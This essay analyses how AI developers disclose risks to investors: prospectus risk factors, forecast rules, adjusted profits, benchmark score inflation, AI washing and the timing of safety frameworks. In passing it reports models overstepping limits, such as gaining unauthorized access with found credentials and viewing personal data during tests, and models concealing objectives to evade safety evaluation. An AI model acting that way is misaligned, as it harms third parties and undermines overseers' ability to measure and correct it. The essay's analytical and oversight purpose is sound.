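When a company warns that its systems "could" leak customers' data, it implies that they have not yet done so. If they have, the warning is misleading even though it is literally true.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such flaws could damage its business. In the next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's shares fell. A federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed in 2021, even though Google had fixed the flaw before the quarterly reports appeared. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

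Facebook learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on many of its users. For more than two years afterward, it told investors only that someone might misuse its data. It paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charge that this was misleading. Shareholders also sued, and Facebook argued that readers understand risk factors to be about the future. The same appeals court rejected this argument in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

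These cases matter because AI developers often find a weakness, fix it and move on. A developer whose model has broken into a stranger's computer may consider the matter closed after improving its controls. The Alphabet ruling suggests that a company cannot describe a danger as hypothetical just because it has fixed the weakness.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely revise their warnings after an incident. They compared reports of harm caused by AI systems with the risk factors of the companies involved. In 845 cases, the company had warned of that type of harm both before and after the incident. In 88% of those cases, it left the warning unchanged or changed it without adding anything about that risk. It named the technology, product or harm in less than 3% of them, and reported the incident itself in about 1%. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its warnings without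 acknowledging that the harm it warned of had already happened. Many of these incidents were probably too small to matter to investors in such large companies, so omitting them was not necessarily unlawful.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted by ABC News.

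### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). In the September draft, they already took up about 80 pages, while the description of the business took up 48, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

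The best-known sentence in Anthropic's S-1 begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns it describes are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users lack appropriate safeguards. Other warnings deal with the company's own operations. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a passage on how Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, that is, pursuing aims their developers did not intend, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models.

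The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The company also warned that, because models now contribute to AI research, progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

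Mills called the filing "unusually candid". Few companies tell prospective shareholders that they might be unable to control their main source of revenue, but Anthropic acknowledged that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. The sentence about existential risk supports his complaint, because in it Anthropic reports that people have raised concerns without stating whether it shares them or how likely it considers the outcome. By contrast, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity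 at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

He also noticed that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The risk factors warn that progress could outrun the company's safeguards. Rapid progress reads there like a hazard that may or may not arrive, but Anthropic is trying to bring it about.

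Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they use different standards. Anthropic's prospectus is frank compared with those of other companies, but restrained compared with what the company's chief executive and some of its researchers believe. Legal caution may explain part of this restraint, since a company can defend the word "could" more easily than a probability such as 10%.

Warnings about extinction also probably deter few investors, because someone who fears that AI will kill everybody can't avoid that risk by buying other companies' shares. The warning about measuring alignment is a more credible sign of candor, because Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, and those customers have little reason to like the warning.

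The risk factors are less specific about money. In the September draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain but did not disclose how much it was spending, according to The Straits Times. Elsewhere that month, it reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Unlike a general warning about limited resources, a series of such figures would help investors see whether the company was cutting back.

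### The same risks in Anthropic's risk report

Two months before filing publicly, Anthropic published a long safety report, the *Risk Report* (2026). Much of it covers the same dangers as the prospectus, but in it the company estimates how likely they are. The first row of the table quotes the September draft of the prospectus, and the other rows use the version published in October.

| Subject | Prospectus | Risk report |
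|---|---|---|
| Models that know they are being tested | "Significant limitation" on assessing safety | A listed limitation, since this awareness may be more common than the company believes |
| Models that hide what they can do or want | Models have become better at concealing objectives and behavior | "Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" |
| Misaligned models | Could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" |
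| Misaligned models used inside the company | Could undermine safety research and future models | Catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |

The two columns do not contradict each other, because an event that "could" happen may also be very unlikely. But their emphasis differs as the companies' incentives would predict. The companies give investors a list of what might go wrong, because investors can sue over a missing warning. They give officials, customers and researchers, who want to know whether the models are safe enough to use, an argument that the risks are mostly low. An investor who reads only the prospectus cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the chance of severe misalignment is one in ten or one in a million.

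The documents could differ in this way because they have different purposes, even if the company had no wish to mislead. A risk report has to reach a conclusion, while companies normally don't give probabilities for the risk factors in a prospectus. Anthropic also described the weaknesses of its argument in the risk report, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

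In the risk report, Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment unlikely partly because of its own alignment assessment. Anyone who relies on that assessment should also know that, two months later, the company warned investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline. The risk report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Since Anthropic warned in the prospectus that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, a favorable review by a misaligned model would be weak evidence.

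METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, checked part of the argument. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was, in the reviewers' words, "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

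SpaceX used about 38 pages of a 277-page prospectus for risk factors, according to The Straits Times. That is roughly 14%, less than half Anthropic's share, even though SpaceX also has to cover the risks of its rockets and satellites.

Some of SpaceX's AI warnings are nevertheless quite specific. Its *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, warns that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, bring a heightened risk of explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual imagery. It discloses that authorities in several countries are already investigating allegations that people used the company's AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children. It also mentions class action lawsuits, a US inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children, and an Irish privacy investigation that began in February 2026.

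By disclosing these proceedings, SpaceX avoids presenting a current problem as a future one, though it refers to the images themselves only as "potential" or alleged. The same part of the filing lists many hazards, including "AI deception", which appears without explanation between sycophancy and consumer protection. The company gives the most detail where regulators and courts are already involved. Anthropic pays much more attention than SpaceX does to dangers that have not yet led to lawsuits.

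OpenAI has not made its filing public, so investors cannot yet compare its risk factors with Anthropic's. If OpenAI and later developers copy the sentence about existential risk, it will become standard text in Hanley and Hoberg's sense. Investors would then learn little from it about which developer is more dangerous, as happened with the cybersecurity warnings after 2011.

### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

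Companies that list their risks for investors may leave out harms that cost investors nothing. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents of harm involving AI since 2016 from three public databases. For 1,901 of them, a company responsible for the system had filed risk factors both before and after the incident. The researchers used Claude models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

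In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before or after the incident. Alphabet's risk factors covered the type of harm in one November 2024 incident, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They did not cover the type of harm in another incident that month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%.

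Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society. These harms are damage to the supply of reliable information, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Disclosure of other risks has improved greatly in recent years.

| Type of harm | Never disclosed, earlier incidents | Never disclosed, recent incidents |
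|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discrimination and toxic content harming groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Harms to society as a whole | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

If a company warns of many risks, some of its warnings will match incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. Earlier warnings covered 1% of the harms to society, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

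Materiality is the most likely explanation. A person who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, which makes the harm a cost to the company. Almost nobody can sue over a society's news becoming less reliable. But Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost, so some companies may have failed to disclose risks that did matter to investors. The true coverage is probably below half, because the study counted even a general sentence about the company's AI as a warning.

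The study does not cover Anthropic's prospectus, which does better on at least one of these points. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Chakravorti objects that such harms appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the risk factors with a register of 103 AI risks he had compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned the loss of professional skills that can follow from it.

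Even if shareholders eventually pay for some of the harm to others, they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a model caused $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. Anthropic itself warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

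Chakravorti therefore proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already by law balance investors' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects, as it tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware, where it is incorporated, also requires a periodic statement on how it has served those people, though Chakravorti finds that the company's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A new statement would have the same weakness if the company could choose what to measure and nobody outside checked what it reported.

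## Capability claims, forecasts and self-defined measures

SpaceX told investors in its IPO filing that the next version of its Grok model would have "multiple trillions of parameters" (the numbers adjusted during training). It called this a "step change" in reasoning and intelligence. Auditors do not check such predictions, although the article *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) describes the target as part of the SEC's "audited annals". If the new Grok disappoints, investors will find it hard to show that SpaceX misled them, because an honest forecast can also turn out wrong.

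### The safe harbour for forecasts

In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a safe harbor for forecasts, because fear of lawsuits had made them reluctant to publish them. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* prevents investors from winning a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that whoever made or approved the forecast knew it was false. Read literally, the law protects even a forecast the company knows is false, if the warnings are meaningful. Critics called this a "license to lie", though some courts refuse to treat a warning as meaningful if it hides a problem the company already knows about.

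The law covers management's plans for products as well as financial projections, so a statement about what next year's model will do probably qualifies. Claims about what today's model can do are not forecasts, so they don't qualify. The law also doesn't require a company to update its forecasts. If a developer predicts in January that its next model will run a laboratory unaided, and no longer expects this in March, it doesn't have to tell anyone to keep the safe harbour's protection. The SEC can still sue over a dishonest forecast, because the protection applies only to private lawsuits.

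A company going public gets no such protection, and investors have little to check its forecasts against. The safe harbour applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. US prospectuses therefore tend to leave out revenue forecasts.

SpaceX took less legal risk with the phrase "step change" than it would have by promising a particular score on a named test by December, which anyone could have checked. Courts usually assume that reasonable investors don't rely on vague optimism. The exclusion may therefore discourage precise claims about future models more than exaggerated ones.

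The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that, because of the exclusion, companies going public make almost no public forecasts, which harms reasonable investors. Large investors are probably harmed less than small ones, since they can talk to the underwriters' analysts, who make their own forecasts. The safe harbour is not yet available to OpenAI. It can now cover Anthropic's forecasts, except any made in connection with the IPO, because Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November.

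### Forecasts in mergers with shell companies

For several years, companies could get around the exclusion by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and then has about two years to find a private company to merge with. The merger makes the private company listed without an IPO of its own. Because the SPAC was already listed, lawyers generally assumed that the safe harbour covered forecasts about the merger. The sponsors who set up a SPAC typically receive 20% of its shares, which are worthless if no merger happens, so they have a reason to accept an optimistic forecast.

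*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that 80% of SPAC mergers came with at least one financial forecast, and that the average forecast extended nearly four years ahead. Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts whose outcomes were known. They should have met about half if the forecasts had been unbiased. According to the paper's online appendix, they met 42% of 102 one-year-ahead forecasts and 21% of 39 two-year-ahead forecasts.

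On average, these companies forecast revenue growth of 116% a year, compared with actual growth of 41% at companies that had recently gone public through an ordinary IPO. The average five-year forecast assumed growth that only about 3% of IPO companies had achieved. Only 38% of the companies gave any guidance in the year after the merger, and it looked about seven months ahead on average. Blankespoor and colleagues also cite a review of 22 studies from 11 countries where companies publish forecasts at their IPOs. Most of those studies found the forecasts too optimistic, so the problem is not limited to SPACs.

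*Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) examined who believed the forecasts in 373 mergers. When a company forecast faster growth, small investors bought more of its shares and Twitter users mentioned it more. Large investors showed no consistent reaction. Over the next year, companies with higher forecasts had worse share returns and were more likely to face class action lawsuits over false or misleading statements. However, companies with very high forecasts often had little revenue when they made them. After adjustment for past revenue, a higher forecast no longer predicted a larger shortfall, so the forecast may partly have reflected a young and risky business.

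SpaceNews reported "wildly missed revenue projections" at space companies that had listed by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). The SEC's *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies, Shell Companies, and Projections* (2024) then made the legal safe harbour for forecasts unavailable to SPACs. In some cases the private company must now sign the registration statement and take responsibility for it, and anyone making a forecast about the merger must disclose the main assumptions behind it. The rule also gives guidance on forecasts in other filings. PitchBook (2026) says the earlier SPAC forecasts probably helped mediocre companies to list, and it names AI and defence technology as leading targets for the new generation of SPACs.

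Investors can judge a forecast better if they know what it rests on. An investor group complained in a letter that SpaceX's amended filing of 3 June did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left by late March. The filing also omitted a post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Both facts bear on whether xAI could deliver a step change. But Musk's post was public, so many investors probably knew of it.

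### Profits that a company defines for itself

The closest precedent in financial reporting for a developer's self-chosen test results is "adjusted" profit, which a company calculates by leaving out costs it considers unrepresentative. Excluding these costs can turn a loss into a profit.

| | Under accounting standards | By the company's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2025 | Operating loss of $2.6 billion | Adjusted EBITDA of $6.6 billion |
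| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion |

The SpaceX figures come from Digital Applied (2026). EBITDA means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years in which a company uses it. An AI developer's equipment includes chips that it may replace within a few years, so EBITDA leaves out one of the developer's largest costs.

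Mowshowitz quotes Bloomberg's figures for Anthropic of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted operating margin, which imply an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. That is about $2.4 billion better than the standard result. The $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations would explain most of the gap if Anthropic excluded it. Excluding the charge makes sense if it will not recur, but less so if employees keep donating shares every year.

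After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress told the SEC to regulate companies' self-defined financial measures. Under Regulation G, which took effect in 2003, a listed company that publishes an adjusted figure must also give the nearest standard figure and a reconciliation, which lists every item added or removed to get from one to the other. Suppose a company with an operating loss of $100 million adds back $150 million of pay in shares and $30 million of restructuring costs, and reports an adjusted profit of $80 million. The company may publish the $80 million, but readers can see what it added back and decide whether pay in shares is a real cost. In a prospectus, a companion rule also requires the company to show the standard figure at least as prominently as the adjusted one.

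Frank Heflin and Charles Hsu found in 2008 that, after the regulation, companies excluded fewer costs and their published earnings met or beat analysts' forecasts less often. In the same year, Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay reported that the costs companies excluded were more often genuinely temporary. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had previously excluded the most questionable costs.

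But Kolev and colleagues also found signs that managers had adapted by moving recurring expenses into "special items", a category for unusual costs that investors expect a company to exclude. Regulation G therefore improved the figures without ending the distortion. Adjusted measures later became nearly universal among large US companies.

A similar rule for benchmark scores could require a developer to publish, beside its headline score, what the released model scores in a single attempt at ordinary settings, and to list everything it did differently to get the headline score. Judging by Regulation G, this would help, but some developers would start tuning their models to do well on the required tests at ordinary settings.

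Companies also define annualized revenue for themselves, often as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a developer's monthly revenue rises steadily from $100 million in January to $1.2 billion in December, it earns $7.8 billion over the year, but its annualized revenue in December is $14.4 billion. The larger figure is a better guide to next year only if customers keep paying at December's rate.

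When a company grows fast, small differences in method lead to large differences in forecasts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated that revenue would be about $82 billion next year if the third quarter's slowdown continued. Its forecasts using growth rates measured directly from the filing were all $193 billion or more.

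### How a true benchmark score can mislead

SpaceX told investors in its filing that Grok had reached "frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning". It cited Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark for comparing AI models that consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Even if the score is correct, investors may learn little from it about how Grok compares with its rivals at the work customers pay for.

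The choice of test alone can create an apparent lead. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Its model will come out ahead on about ten of them, by luck or because the two models have different overall strengths, and the developer can choose to publish only those ten. Tests can also become too easy to distinguish the best models from good ones, as GPQA Diamond has now that leading models score above 90% on it.

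A model's score also varies from run to run. If its average is 80% and the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 83% on average. The developer could report only that best run without fabricating any data.

Testing many versions of a model has the same effect. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied as in the previous example, the best would score about 84%. Meta then advertised second place on the site for an "experimental" version it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

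More computing power can raise a score too. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a math problem 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. If it makes 64 attempts and submits its most common answer, it will almost always be right. In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a math competition. Grok 3's best score came from 64 attempts per problem, and xAI left out o3-mini-high's score using the same method. On first attempts, o3-mini-high was ahead.

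OpenAI's o3 model shows a similar gap. In December 2024 an early version scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% with about 172 times as much computing power. The version OpenAI released the following April scored 53% at its medium setting. Customers who had read about the 88% score were buying a different, much cheaper model.

A model's training data may also contain the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems in open-source software, and the original programmers' solutions are on the internet. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some of those solutions from memory and that many of the problems they failed had faulty tests.

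Even an uncontaminated score may measure something narrower than the work it represents. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The tests check whether a program works, while maintainers also care whether others can read the code and whether it breaks something else. METR studied systems from mid-2024 to late 2025 and did not let them respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer could, so the gap may be smaller with current systems in ordinary use.

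The same choices can make a model look less dangerous. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts. If the developer allows one attempt, the reported success rate is 10%, but if it allows 20 and counts any success, the rate is about 88%. A developer could put the first figure in its safety report and the second in a presentation to customers who want to test their own defenses, and both would be true. The second is more relevant to safety, because a real attacker can usually try again. Choosing the number of attempts before testing, and publicly registering that choice, would prevent a developer from picking whichever figure suits the audience.

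### AI washing

Regulators have so far acted mainly against companies whose AI did none of what they claimed. The best-known US cases involve small companies.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
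| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Settlement without a penalty, 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Workers overseas completed them by hand | Founder charged with fraud, 2025 |

Some of these cases involved fundraising. According to prosecutors, Nate's founder raised more than $40 million from investors by making false claims about the company's technology. Presto went public in 2022 by merging with a SPAC.

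Investors also bring their own lawsuits. Stanford Law School and Cornerstone Research counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The SEC has told companies to define what they mean by AI and to substantiate their claims about it, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe.

There is weak evidence that exaggeration peaks when companies sell shares. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, write that Anand and others found inflated AI claims concentrated immediately before share issues. Wen and Guo's own study of Chinese listed companies compares how much each company talks about AI with signs of real investment, such as patents, job advertisements and computing equipment. They first looked for quarters in which a company was in the top 25% of its industry for talk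 and the bottom 25% for investment, and found 21,847 among 88,412 company-quarters. Only about 22,100 could have been in the top 25% for talk, so almost every company that talked a lot about AI would have to be among those that invested least. That is hard to believe, so their results are a poor basis for conclusions about how common AI washing is.

The established cases are also a poor guide to frontier developers, whose systems do work. An investigator could refute Nate's claim by finding the workers who were typing in the orders, but no similar discovery would refute a claim of "frontier-level performance", because the model did get the score.

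When large companies exaggerate, they usually overstate what their technology can do or how soon it will be ready. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live images. Google had actually given it still pictures and written prompts, then edited the result. In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon advanced AI features would reach its Siri assistant. Both companies had working technology, so regulators who look only for products that don't exist would miss claims like these.

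### Warnings as advertisements

Critics argue that a developer advertises its product when it warns that the product is dangerous, because a model that could help destroy civilization must be very capable, and capable models are worth a lot of money. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about a technology but presents them as warnings.

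In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and the decision attracted worldwide press coverage. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been sincere, since caution had few drawbacks and nobody knew how people would use such models. But the episode shows that a developer can gain a lot of publicity by warning of a danger that does not materialize.

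People who give these warnings have often risked their own money or given up their jobs to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later, after public criticism, that it would not take back former employees' shares. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn the public. If the warnings were only a sales pitch, employees who own shares would have no reason to leave before collecting the profits.

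Safety positions can also hurt the companies that take them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about limits on use rather than warnings, but a company that wanted only to advertise its models' power would have been unlikely to provoke one of the world's largest customers.

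These examples are good evidence that some of the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that any particular corporate warning is, because the people who resigned made sacrifices that the companies did not. Anthropic's prospectus also fits badly with the advertising theory. If the company believed that warnings of danger sold shares, it would probably have emphasized existential risk, but Mowshowitz found it "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

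A sincere warning can still raise a share price. When Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, investors could reasonably conclude that the models were good at hacking, whatever the company's motive. But the disclosure also gave customers a reason to keep those models away from their sensitive systems, which a company would not normally do in an advertisement.

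## Developers' safety reports in the years they raised money

The record from 2024 to 2026 mostly doesn't show that developers published safety reports later, left more out of them or weakened their safety frameworks when they were raising money, as would be expected if share sales distorted the reports. Late reports were most common in the spring and summer of 2025, whether or not the developer was raising money, and Anthropic disclosed some of its most embarrassing failures while it was preparing its IPO. The best evidence for such an effect is a change Anthropic made to its safety framework six days before it submitted its draft prospectus.

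### What a safety report contains

Anthropic (2025) publishes system cards with its new models, describing the models' abilities, known limitations, training and safety test results. The tests include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's important models. It must describe the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's experts write the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it.

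According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models into three factors: the chance that a model is misaligned in a given way, the harm this would cause, and the fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, which Anthropic rates in words such as "low". If each estimate is half what it should be, the result is an eighth of what it should be, though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

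### Where the developer decides

Developers choose which dangers to test for. Anthropic's framework covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research. It leaves out hacking, presumably because the company considers hacking less likely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Mowshowitz found the omission odd, given how much trouble hacking by AI models had already caused.

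A test's result depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts or asking it to reason step by step. It thought these omissions were unlikely to have made its models look much less capable than they were. The admission appears in the log of policy changes on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

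In the same log, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have crossed a threshold in its framework at the time. But it said that ruling out this capability required judgments "more subjective than we would like". By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

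Anthropic can redact a report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. Its framework requires an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, asks for one. Otherwise, the framework requires a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders or the Trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive.

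A developer also decides when a report is ready, and a rushed report may contain errors. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on the Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

### Six developers compared

The table pairs each funding round or listing with a model the developer released around the same time. It also includes Google and Meta for comparison, since both were already listed and made no similar share sale in spring 2025.

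| Developer | Fundraising | Model | Delay before safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.5 billion, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | None |
| Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None for the system card, 5 days for a separate report on sabotage |
| OpenAI | $6.6 billion, October 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | None |
| OpenAI | $40 billion, March 2025 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card |
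| OpenAI | $110 billion, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | None |
| xAI | $10 billion in debt and shares, July 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | None |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong IPO, January 2026 | GLM-4.7, December 2025 | No separate safety report |
| Google DeepMind | No share sale | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | About 3 weeks |
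| Meta | No share sale | Llama 4, April 2025 | None, but the model card covered safety only briefly |

Three of the eight models released near a fundraising had a late or missing safety report. If a third of reports were late or missing regardless of fundraising, at least three out of eight would be late or missing more than half the time. Zhipu's IPO probably doesn't explain its missing report either, because the company did not normally publish safety reports.

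The other late reports, including Google's, date from between March and July 2025. OpenAI had also been slow in 2024, when it took 87 days to publish a system card for GPT-4o, but it published the card almost two months before its next funding round.

Changes to safety frameworks suggest a link with fundraising a little more strongly. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about two weeks after announcing its $40 billion round. The new version allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its deadline in May, and finished the framework in August, after raising $10 billion. But Google revised its framework twice that year without a share sale, and Meta published its first in February. Zhipu promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had not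 done so by the end of 2025.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise on 24 February, twelve days after the company announced its $30 billion funding round. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

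*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organization GovAI, analyzes the changes to Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now recommends protection against theft by foreign governments for the whole industry instead of committing to it as a company. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the framework. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it described as nonbinding. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduced at a similar cost.

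The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought the company had let people believe the promise was binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The old framework also gave Anthropic a reason to distort its own findings. If a test result would force the company to stop work for months, the company gains a lot by deciding that the model is just below the threshold. The new version has no automatic pause, so an honest finding would disrupt the company's work less. Williams and Freund therefore came to see the new version more favorably, although they objected that Anthropic would largely be judging itself.

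### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the framework four more times by July, as it prepared its IPO.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Nearest fundraising event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Dropped the promise to pause, added risk reports and safety goals | 12 days after the $30 billion round |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research | 49 days after the round |
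| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | 33 days before the confidential filing |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | 6 days before the confidential filing |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Raised the research threshold, let fewer staff see unredacted reports, required the company to disclose redactions | 37 days after the confidential filing |

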